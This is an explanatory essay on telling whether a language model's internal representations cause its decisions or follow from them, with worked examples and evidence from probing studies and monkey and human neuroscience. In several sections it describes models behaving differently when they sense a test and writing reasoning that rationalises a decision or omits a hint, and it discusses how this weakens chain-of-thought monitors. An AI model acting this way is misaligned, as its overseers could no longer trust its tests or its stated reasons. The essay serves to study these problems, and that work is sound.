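# Telling whether a language model's internal representation caused its decision or followed from it

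## What does it mean for a representation to come before or after a decision?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. As it runs, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can read information from these, such as whether a request is harmful or which answer the model is likely to give. A pattern in the activations that carries information about a variable is called a representation of that variable. Finding a representation does not show whether it influenced what the model did. To find out, interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, borrow ideas from the statistics and philosophy of causation.

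Suppose a user asks a model for instructions to build a weapon, and the model writes out some reasoning and then declines. The reasoning includes the remark "This appears to be a test", an example from *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). The model's activations encode the same thing. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it.

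In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused 79.8% of the time when its reasoning said that the user was testing its safety limits, and 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test. Zhuang and Aranguri call this link correlative, so it does not establish that the model refused because it took the request for a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports an experiment on the prompt itself, in which a cue that signals a safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, and of benign requests by 3.9. The cue therefore caused refusals, but the experiment does not show whether it did so by making the model believe it was being tested.

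A belief here is a representation of how things stand (for example, that a request is harmful). The term implies nothing about conscious experience. A decision is the internal state that settles what the model will do or answer. The output is separate and comes later.

### The wiring and what it rules out

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream, and attention, a mechanism inside the layers, brings in information from earlier positions. The model uses the vector from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.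 The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes in this way before its final answer.

Anyone who has the model can inspect all of these connections. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes them as two channels. The first is attention, through which an activation can draw on the layer below at its own position and at earlier ones, so information moves up through the layers and forward through the text. The second is the generated token, which is the only way for information from the top layer to get back to the bottom. The token carries little information, at most log₂(100,000) or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000.

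Suppose a model with 40 layers computes a result at layer 30 while processing the tenth token. At the eleventh token, layer 31 can use that result, but layer 5 can't unless the result influenced which token came eleventh. Otherwise the model has to compute the result again in an earlier layer or do without it. In an experiment by Biran and colleagues, cited by Tirosh and colleagues, models answering two-step questions sometimes solved the first step in too late a layer to finish the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of those failures.

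He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the same fact in terms of depth in *Ceiling of a Task*. A longer prompt makes the computation wider, but only writing tokens and feeding them back in makes it deeper. It follows, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point. These limits apply to the standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, but not to every language model. For example, Tirosh and colleagues built a variant that feeds its probabilities for the most likely next tokens back into the bottom of the network.

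The model's architecture rules out some causal explanations. At a single token position, nothing at layer 30 can have influenced layer 10. If a belief and a decision were each located at one place in the network, comparing their locations would often show which could affect the other.

However, a belief is a variable that the researcher defines, and the network may not keep it in one place. The network may copy it from position to position, spread it over many units, or recompute it after each new token. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a small network that compares faces, in which two hidden units together represent whether the expressions match. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that edit many attention heads, positions and layers together because a feature may extend across all of them. A researcher who finds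 "this is a test" at layer 25 and the refusal at layer 30 has found one place where each can be read, but the refusal could already be present at layer 20 in a form that the researcher's instrument misses.

Researchers usually read a variable from a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained for that purpose. The simplest probe is a direction in the space of activations, and its score is how far a given activation points along that direction. In steering, researchers add a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs and watch how behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies both probing and steering to six open models.

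The position of a remark in the text also doesn't show whether it came before the decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could decode a model's final answer from its activations before the reasoning began. A remark in the third sentence of a chain of thought may therefore come after the decision, even if it appears hundreds of tokens before the output and readers take it for a step towards the answer.

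### Five ways to connect a belief and a decision

Whether a representation comes before or after a decision should be defined by cause and effect, not by position. On the usual definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, if C is a cause of E, then changing C in the right way changes E. So a representation comes before a decision if changing the representation would change the decision, and after it if changing the decision would change the representation.

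Changing C "in the right way" means that the change reaches E only through C. In the encyclopedia's example, giving patients a drug speeds their recovery through a placebo effect, although the drug itself does nothing. Steering can have a similar problem. Feng and colleagues point out that a direction that encodes "this is a test" may overlap with one that drives refusal directly, so adding it could raise refusals even if the belief plays no part. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a related problem in an experiment that steered a belief to see whether predictions in later layers would follow. The belief representation already contained the prediction as a component, so the paper adds a check that steers only along directions that leave the prediction unchanged.

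In the simplest structure, the belief causes the decision. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested for this where two beliefs competed. When they amplified the representation of the belief the model had not acted on, the model's choice shifted towards that belief significantly more often than chance.

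A decision can also cause a belief. For example, a model might settle on refusing, and that state might then produce the belief "this is a test", which appears in the chain of thought as the reason for refusing. The stated reason would be a rationalisation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that models steered towards wrong answers sometimes reasoned from made-up premises.

A common cause is a third variable that produces both the belief and the decision, so that they correlate even though neither affects the other. Falling air pressure, for example, lowers a barometer's reading and helps bring on a storm. For evaluation awareness, the prompt's formatting is a plausible common cause. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a probe for "this is a test" that misclassified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after researchers rewrote them in a benchmark's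 format. Training that separated format from context reduced the error to 7.2%. If benchmark formatting also makes a model more likely to refuse, the first probe's score and the refusal rate will rise together even if neither affects the other.

In Zhuang and Aranguri's data, the gap in refusal is about 45 points when all samples are pooled but about 35 when every prompt counts equally, so part of the raw gap comes from which prompts drew the remark. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critique of the work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, accepts that their edits show causal influence but finds that features of the input alone largely predict which belief dominates. A correlation between such a belief and a choice could therefore come from the input.

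Researchers apply the same causal diagram to written reasoning. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024), the instruction can cause both the chain of thought and the answer, or the chain of thought can fully determine the answer. Left-to-right attention permits either. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds that when the chain of thought and the answer share a common cause, the chain of thought is more like an explanation of a hidden belief than reasoning.

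An unused copy is information that researchers can read from the activations but that the later computation leading to the output does not use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information in a usable format from information that a system uses, which allows for unused copies. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Researchers can read from its activations an estimate of the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. When they steered that estimate across a range of 0.93 nats, the unit of entropy, the actual entropy moved by 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. A representation that controlled entropy would have moved it by nearly the whole range. The estimate may still serve some other purpose, which the researchers did not test for.

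Finally, a belief and a decision can influence each other through the text a model generates. Suppose a model leans slightly towards refusing, writes that the request may be a test, and then processes its own sentence, which strengthens both the suspicion and the leaning. Whether the belief caused the decision has a single answer only when researchers attach a time to each variable, such as the belief at sentence two and the decision at sentence five, so that causes always precede their effects. Zhuang and Aranguri cut chains of thought just before the remark about a test and let Qwen3-32B continue. In 66% of the continuations the model wrote a similar remark again, usually within four sentences, so removing the remark had not removed whatever produced it.

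### A worked example

Let V be 1 when the belief "this is a test" is present and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 when the model decides to refuse and 0 otherwise. Over many runs, each is 1 half the time, and they agree in 90% of runs. So both are 1 in 45% of runs, both are 0 in 45%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5%.

The belief V may cause the decision D, with V present half the time and D matching it with probability 0.9. D may instead cause V, with the same probabilities. Or a common cause C, present half the time, may drive both, with V and D each matching C independently with probability q. V and D then agree when both match C or neither does, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.9, which gives q ≈ 0.947. All three accounts predict the same frequencies for the four combinations of V and D, so recording more runs would not distinguish them.

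Intervening on a representation V can show whether it caused a decision D. Causal theorists write P(D = 1 | V = 1) for how often D is 1 in runs where V happens to be 1, and P(D = 1 | do(V = 1)) for how often D is 1 when someone sets V to 1.

| | V causes D | D causes V | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe V = 1: how often is D = 1? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Set V to 1: how often is D = 1? | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
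| Set D to 1: how often is V = 1? | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Setting V cuts it off from whatever normally produces it. If D was one of V's causes, or the two shared a cause, D is unaffected and still equals 1 with probability 0.5. The researcher needs both experiments because setting V alone cannot distinguish a rationalisation from a common cause.

Suppose that V does cause D, and that the network also contains an exact copy of V, called W, that nothing later in the network uses. W agrees with D in 90% of runs, just as V does, and a probe reads both equally well. But setting V to 1 makes D equal 1 with probability 0.9, while setting W to 1 leaves that probability at 0.5. So a failed edit shows only that the edited copy didn't cause the decision, and another copy of the same belief may have caused it. The causal structure can also vary between runs. If V causes D in half the runs and a common cause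 produces both in the other half, V and D still agree in 90% of runs, but setting V to 1 makes D equal 1 with probability 0.7.

Timing can sometimes replace an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a theorem by Judea Pearl that if variables can cause only later ones, observed frequencies determine the whole causal diagram. The theorem requires that there are no hidden common causes, that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, and that two technical conditions hold. Language models are unlikely to meet these requirements. Any diagram of beliefs and decisions leaves out a vast number of activations, any of which could be a hidden common cause, and exact copies such as V and W make some combinations impossible. Even if we knew for certain that V came before D, that would rule out only one column of the table, the one where D causes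 V.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to distinguish the claims that each kind of evidence supports. Activations that predict refusal show that refusal is decodable at that layer, but they would also predict it if an earlier concept caused both. Editing the activations shows an average effect on the prompts tested. Even if V causes D, this average doesn't establish whether the model would have complied without the belief in a particular run where V = 1 and D = 1. When V is set to 0, D still equals 1 in 10% of runs, and in some or all of these the model may refuse whatever it believes. The averages therefore show only that the belief made the difference in between 89% and 100% of runs where V = 1 and D = 1.

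### Monitoring and editing

Developers read activations and chains of thought partly to catch bad behaviour. Korbak and colleagues recommend automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious cases, but warn that the text is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. If the decision came first and the text only rationalises it, a monitor can still catch bad decisions fairly well as long as they keep producing that text. It will miss the same decision when the model writes something else, and the reason it gives for the cases it catches will be wrong.

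Whether V causes D matters more when developers edit V. They might suppress V during testing to learn how the model will behave after release, when nobody is testing it. If V causes D, refusals drop from 50% to 10%, and the developers correctly learn that the model will refuse less after release. If instead C is benchmark formatting and causes both V and D, suppressing V leaves refusals at 50%, which looks reassuring. But after release the formatting is gone, so C is always 0 and refusals fall to about 5%.

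## If a decision can be read from activations, what does that say about its cause?

Research on what a model has decided usually starts with a probe, because training one takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged. A probe can predict a refusal before the model starts writing it whether the pattern it reads causes the decision, results from it, shares a cause with it, or is a copy that nothing uses, so successful prediction alone doesn't show what makes the model refuse. Neuroscientists met the same problem in the 1990s, when they found cells in monkeys' brains whose firing predicted the animals' choices, and they have since tried several ways to solve it.

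### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to train a linear probe for refusal. They run the model on 2,000 prompts and, for each prompt, save the activations at one layer and token position as a vector h. They label the vector 1 if the model went on to refuse and 0 if it complied. The probe gives each vector the score w·h + b, where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probe puts less probability on the right label. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs not used in training.

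Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. If the model refuses 80% of the prompts, a probe that always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three refused prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two answered prompts score 0.6 and 0.2, the refused prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

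A probe can also score well by memorising. A vector in a large model has thousands of numbers, so a probe can almost always find weights that separate 55 prompts, whichever labels the researcher gives them. Testing on new prompts catches this, but testing on new samples of the same prompts doesn't. Researchers can also check for memorising with a control task, in which they give every prompt a random label, keep that label for all samples of the prompt, and train the same kind of probe again. Random labels are unrelated to anything the model computes, so any success comes from the probe learning which prompt is which. If the AUC is 0.95 for refusals and 0.93 for random labels, the 0.95 is very weak evidence that the model represents refusal. If the AUC for random labels is near 0.5, the probe is probably reading something that the model computed, though the model may not use it.

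The complexity of the probe matters too. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains enough information to identify an object, since the rest of the visual system has nothing else to work from. A linear decoder can't extract that information, but a sufficiently complex one could, and by that standard the retina would already represent cats and chairs. Researchers keep their probes simple, assuming that the next layer can read whatever a linear probe can. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the next layer could use the information. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in another format.

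### Harding's three criteria

Harding draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose that a set of activations represents a property when it meets three criteria: Information, Use and Misrepresentation.

A probe tests Information. Let Z be the property, such as whether the model will refuse, and let H(Z) be its entropy, the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations. The information that the activations h carry about Z is

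I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of h. No probe can do better than an ideal reader, so a probe's expected loss is at least H(Z | h). If the model refuses half the time, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits proves that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about refusal. A probe with a loss of 1 bit proves nothing, because a better probe might exist.

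Harding proposes a removal test for Use, which edits the activations so that they carry less information about Z, leaves everything else about them unchanged, and checks whether the model does its task worse. Nobody knows how the later layers read Z, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the edit to make every successful and plausible probe less certain about Z. Harding says that defining "plausible" is an open problem. Leaving everything else unchanged is also hard, because the same activations carry information about many properties at once, a problem Feng and colleagues raised for steering.

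Misrepresentation requires that the activations can be wrong. In Harding's made-up example, the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the error only if BERT has a state that represents the word's part of speech and can get it wrong. Similarly, a representation of "this is a test" should sometimes be active when the user is real, and the model should then behave as it does in tests. The errors of a probe trained on the true labels are therefore worth checking. If the probe classifies a real user as a test and the model also acts as if it were in a test, the probe has probably found something closer to a belief than to a detector of test prompts. This is still a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the representation caused the behavior or followed from it.

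### Causal rules for encoding and decoding models

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions follow from a statistical model of brain activity. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, while a decoding model, like a probe, predicts the condition from brain activity. The condition in a stimulus-based experiment is something the researcher shows the subject before measuring brain activity, and in a response-based experiment it is something the subject does afterwards.

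A feature of brain activity is relevant to encoding if it varies with the condition. It is relevant to decoding if leaving it out makes the prediction worse even when all the other features are available. Weichwald and colleagues give the following rules for a single model.

| Experiment | Model | If a feature is relevant | If a feature is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-based | Encoding | It is an effect of the stimulus | It is not an effect of the stimulus |
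| Stimulus-based | Decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Response-based | Encoding | Inconclusive: it may be a cause | It is not a cause of the response |
| Response-based | Decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Only an encoding model in a stimulus-based experiment supports an unambiguous causal claim whether the result is positive or negative. Because the researcher can assign the stimulus at random, the brain activity can't have caused it, and nothing else can have caused both. The rules assume that the researcher can detect every dependence and that no two effects cancel out exactly.

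A decoding model uses any feature that improves its prediction, whether or not the decoded variable affects that feature. Suppose one activation, X₁, equals the harmfulness of a prompt plus its length, and another, X₂, equals the length alone. The best probe for harmfulness computes X₁ − X₂, so it gives X₂ a large weight although harmfulness has no effect on X₂. If we add X₃, a noisy copy of X₁, harmfulness does affect it, but the probe gives it no weight because it adds no information to X₁ and X₂. The size of a probe's weights is therefore a poor guide to which activations carry the variable. Weichwald and colleagues credit Haufe and colleagues with showing this for linear decoders, and extend it to nonlinear ones.

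A probe trained on a model's own choices is a decoding model in a response-based experiment, the case in the last row of the table. We can't infer whether an activation causes refusal from whether it helps the probe predict refusal.

An activation can't be an effect of a word that the model hasn't written yet. Weichwald and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out that a movement caused the brain activity before it. But the activation can still be an effect of the decision, which also comes before the written refusal. If the decision produces both the activation that the probe reads and the refusal, it is the hidden common cause that makes the last row inconclusive.

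A researcher can create the situation in the first row of the table by adding a cue such as "this is a safety evaluation" to randomly chosen prompts and comparing the average activations with and without it. Any difference is an effect of the cue. Even combined with the finding that such cues increase refusals, this result doesn't rule out that the cue causes the representation and the refusals separately.

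Combining the two kinds of model gives somewhat more information about cause. If a feature varies with the response but adds nothing to a decoder that has all the other features, it is not a direct cause of the response. Similarly, if a feature varies with the stimulus but adds nothing to a decoder of the stimulus that has all the other features, it is only an indirect effect of the stimulus. Weichwald and colleagues applied this second rule to scalp electrical recordings from 18 men instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that rhythms in two higher areas, the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, responded to the instruction only through other brain processes. These rules are less useful in a language model, because whether a cause counts as direct depends on what the researcher measures. The last layer's vector determines the next token's probabilities,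 so once a researcher includes that vector, no earlier activation counts as a direct cause of the token.

### A network that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes could read from a network with what the network used. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black squares and rectangles, until it made no errors. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the others, and the network computes its answer from CLS.

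Huang and Chang then used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. They ran the network on an image with two objects, A and B, and on a second image with A alone, then copied the activations at A's position from the two-object run into the one-object run. Although both images show the same object at that position, copying activations from the middle layers changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. Copying in the opposite direction changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes could recover the count from these middle-layer object tokens only weakly.

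The pattern reversed in the final layers. Probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it had no effect until the final layers.

The object tokens in the final layers seem to hold unused copies of the count, much like the entropy estimate in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The CLS token is harder to interpret. Huang and Chang suggest that the object tokens are still writing to it in the middle layers, so the network may overwrite a patched count before it can affect the answer. If so, the patch failed because of when they applied it, and the count in CLS may still help produce the answer.

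The middle-layer object tokens seem to carry only part of the count. Copying the rectangle's activations from an image with three objects into a run that showed only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. A probe that has to name the exact total would do badly on such a token, even though the network depends on it. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images in one small network and call their explanation preliminary. Their result shows that probes can be wrong in both directions, but not how often this happens in language models.

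### Cells that predict a monkey's choice

In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and moves its eyes to report which way most of them are going. When the motion is very weak, the monkey sometimes chooses left and sometimes right for exactly the same stimulus. In 1996, Britten and colleagues found that the activity of single neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, predicted these choices (recounted in Urai and Murphy, 2016, *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*).

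Choice probability measures this link. Researchers group the trials with one stimulus by the monkey's choice and measure how well the neuron's firing rate separates the two groups. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* (Ziemba, Goris and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation, which is the same as for a probe's AUC. A value of 0.5 means the firing rate predicts the choice no better than chance. Averages of about 0.55 are typical, according to *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* (Parker, 2013), though some studies have found 0.67 or more. Because the stimulus is the same on every trial, differences between stimuli can't explain the link.

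On the feedforward reading, the neuron helps cause the choice. Neurons fire somewhat differently each time the monkey sees the same dots, and on a close call a few extra spikes from cells that respond most to leftward motion tip the decision to the left. On the feedback reading, signals from the areas that form the decision, or from a bias the monkey already had, travel back to MT and change how its cells fire. Macke and Nienborg, in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, add a third possibility, that a common input drives both the neuron and the choice.

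A neuron may also predict the choice only because it is connected to others that influence the choice. The piece of cortex that researchers record from may contain 100,000 neurons or more, so the one next to the electrode is very unlikely to decide anything by itself. Parker explains that neighbouring neurons tend to fire together, so a choice signal in one shows up in the rest. When Parker added a choice signal to one of 40 correlated neurons in a simulation, the other 39 also acquired choice probabilities. Neuroscientists call neurons like these 39 "innocent bystanders". A language model's activations are also heavily correlated, so a probe could easily pick out ones that predict a decision without causing it.

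Researchers first tried to separate the two readings by timing. Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, recorded from V2, an early visual area, while monkeys judged depth. They varied the depth signal randomly during each two-second trial to measure how strongly each moment of the stimulus influenced the choice. That influence peaked early and then declined, but choice probability rose quickly and stayed high. If noise in V2 were driving the choice, choice probability should have declined too, because the activity of visual neurons had little influence on the choice late in the trial. The late choice signal therefore probably came from feedback.

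Feedback may be only part of the explanation. Urai and Murphy describe a model by Wimmer and colleagues in which noise in MT influences the choice early in a trial and feedback takes over later. The model reproduced the steady choice probability, and its further predictions held in the original recordings by Britten and colleagues. Timing is also unreliable evidence of cause in general. Parker points out that if C sends the same signal to A and B but it reaches B first, B will appear to drive A.

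Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, used a different test. Monkeys judged whether they were moving slightly left or right of straight ahead. If a neuron that prefers rightward motion helps cause the choice, it should fire more when the monkey chooses right. Feedback from the choice need not match the neuron's preference. Zaidel and colleagues measured how firing varied with direction when the choice was held fixed, and with choice when the direction was held fixed. In the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), choice signals were strong but largely unrelated to the neurons' direction preferences. Some cells fired more for leftward motion and also more when the monkey chose right. In a second area, MSTd, responses to motion dominated, and in cells with matching preferences for visual and bodily motion, the choice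 signals followed those preferences.

They also found that choice probability is biased towards the feedforward reading. For example, a neuron might receive only feedback about rightward choices. Monkeys mostly choose right when they are moving right, so the neuron would fire more on those trials, and the researcher would conclude that it prefers rightward motion. Its firing would then correlate with choices in its "preferred" direction only because of how the researcher assigned the preference. In a simulation where the direction and choice signals were unrelated, the average choice probability was 0.63.

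If a language model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, a probe trained to detect harmfulness may be detecting the model's refusal instead. A researcher can check by testing the probe on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. This test separates harmfulness from refusal, but it doesn't show which affects the other.

### What happened when researchers silenced the cells

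Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared how well two brain areas predicted monkeys' choices with how much each area affected them. They recorded from MT and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing climbs during a trial as if it were adding up evidence for a choice. The average choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. They then silenced one area or the other by injecting muscimol. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP, which had predicted choices better, reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant over 21 sessions.

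The drug did work in LIP. In a task where the monkeys could freely choose between two targets, they chose targets on the side opposite the injection less often. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas had compensated for LIP and found none.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, did find deficits. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue in four monkeys and examined the first 100 trials separately. All four monkeys became biased against the target on the opposite side. The bias mostly disappeared within a few hundred trials, while the neurons were still silent, so an average over a whole session could have hidden it. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also shrank from one session to the next. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that an area can contribute to a decision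 without being necessary for it. The effect was mainly this bias, with inconsistent changes in sensitivity, so it is weaker support for the idea that LIP adds up the evidence.

Other experiments suggest that activity predicting a decision is far more widespread than activity influencing it. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) found activity related to movement across the whole upper surface of the mouse cortex, but only inactivating visual or frontal areas biased the mice's choices. Ziemba and colleagues found that neurons in two early visual areas predicted one monkey's judgements of texture but not another's on the same task.

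A single site can contain both kinds of signal. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded local field potentials, the summed electrical activity around an electrode, which persist when muscimol stops the neurons from firing. Before the muscimol injection, activity at 70–150 Hz and at 30–70 Hz both predicted choices slightly, with choice probabilities of 0.521 and 0.526. Afterwards, the faster activity fell to 0.501, which is chance, while the slower activity stayed at 0.521. With the local neurons silent, the slower signal could not have been influencing the choice from that site, so it probably reflects input from elsewhere. The researchers could not have distinguished the two signals using only the choice probabilities from before the injection.

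### The readiness potential

Averaging can make a decision appear to start earlier than it did. When people move a finger whenever they feel like it, the electrical potential over the middle of the front of the brain begins a slow shift, called the readiness potential, around two seconds before the movement. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people when they had first felt the intention to move, and they gave times much closer to the movement. The traditional interpretation is that the brain had decided unconsciously well before the person knew.

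Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, offered another explanation. In their model, a quantity x drifts up and down at random and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. Over a short time dt it changes by

dx = (I − kx) dt + noise,

where I is a weak, constant push to move at some point and k is the rate at which x leaks away. Nothing happens two seconds before the movement except more drift.

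The gradual rise comes from how researchers average the recordings. They can't tell when a decision began, so they line up the trials at the moment of movement and average backwards. This selects moments when x was at the threshold, and since x changes slowly, it was usually fairly high just before. If we set I to 0 and the threshold to 1, and ignore the condition that x is reaching the threshold for the first time, the average value of x at t seconds before the movement is e^(−kt). With k = 0.5 per second, that gives 0.14 at four seconds before, 0.37 at two seconds and 0.61 at one second. Across all the moments when x is 0.37, including those that no movement follows, x on average falls back towards 0, even though the averaged curve looks like steady preparation.

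Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with a sound at unpredictable times and asking them to respond quickly. If background drift brings people closer to moving, the fastest responses should come when x is already high. As predicted, a slow shift in voltage preceded the fast responses, and it started well before the sound, when people had no reason to prepare. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (2018), this account places the decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report becoming aware of the decision.

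*Probing for intentions* (2025) shows that the dispute continues. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) found that brain activity became more uniform from trial to trial before actions that people chose to make than before the same actions made on instruction. That points to some consistent preparation in addition to random drift. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) notes that even if Schurger's model is right, the potential still predicts the movement to some extent. A high value of x makes a movement soon more likely but not certain.

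A researcher could produce the same illusion with a language model. Suppose they align many chains of thought at the token where the model commits to an answer, then average a probe's score across the chains at each earlier token. If the score drifts at random and the model commits when it gets high enough, the average will climb smoothly towards the commitment, as if the decision had formed over hundreds of tokens. The researcher can avoid this by aligning the chains at their first token and including those that ended in a different answer. This shows how well the score at each point predicts the answer across all chains, although a score that predicts it moderately well may reflect a leaning and not yet a decision.

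### Where the comparison with transformers fails

Neuroscientists have to infer which brain areas send feedback to which. In a standard transformer, all the connections are known, and later layers can influence earlier ones only through the text that the model writes.

Choice probability also relies on neurons that respond differently to the same stimulus. A language model given the same prompt computes the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences, until the software picks the first token at random. If a researcher samples 500 responses to one prompt, a probe at the end of the prompt gives the same score every time. Its AUC within that prompt has to be 0.5, even if those activations completely determine how likely the model is to refuse. The scores vary later in the text, but there the probe may be detecting words the model has already written.

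Interventions are also much more precise in language models than in brains. Katz and colleagues silenced a ball of tissue with a radius of about 2.5 millimetres and compared behaviour before and after. A researcher can repeat a language model's run exactly, changing a single activation and leaving all the others at that point in the computation as they were. The model's weights don't change between runs, so it can't gradually learn to do without the missing part the way the monkeys studied by Jeurissen and colleagues did. A second copy of the information elsewhere in the network can still hide the effect of an edit.

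Complete access to a model's activations isn't enough to know which ones to edit. Harding observes that we can describe exactly what a network computes from its activations and still know very little about how it handles properties such as the gender of a noun's referent. The same is true of a model's belief that "this is a test". The researcher has to find the activations that carry the belief, then change them without also changing what the model represents about the request.

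## Can experiments on the written reasoning show that it produced the answer?

A chain of thought is much easier to edit than an activation because it is ordinary text. A researcher can delete or rewrite a sentence even when only the model's developer can see its activations. Researchers have used such edits to test whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer, or whether the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote.

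### Three causal graphs

Since attention can draw on both the question and the reasoning, three causal graphs are possible:

- Text-only: question → reasoning → answer
- By-product: question → reasoning, and separately question → answer
- Two-route: question → reasoning → answer, and also question → answer

In the text-only graph, the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. In the by-product graph, the question is a common cause of the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning does not affect the answer. In the two-route graph, the answer depends on both the question and the reasoning. The table lists reported results and whether each graph allows them.

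| Result | Text-only | By-product | Two-route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint changes the answer, but the reasoning never mentions it | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The model answers "no" to a question and to its reverse | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The model gives the same answer without any reasoning | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
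| Changing only the reasoning changes the answer | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |

A model that gives the same answer without written reasoning may still rely on its reasoning when it writes some. Similarly, a student who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 may still copy the last line of their working, even if it is wrong. The causal graph can also differ between questions, so each result applies to the model and task tested.

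### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues devised the hint test in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added hints to prompts that favoured one answer, for example by attributing it to an authority. The models chose that answer more often, but their reasoning didn't mention the hint.

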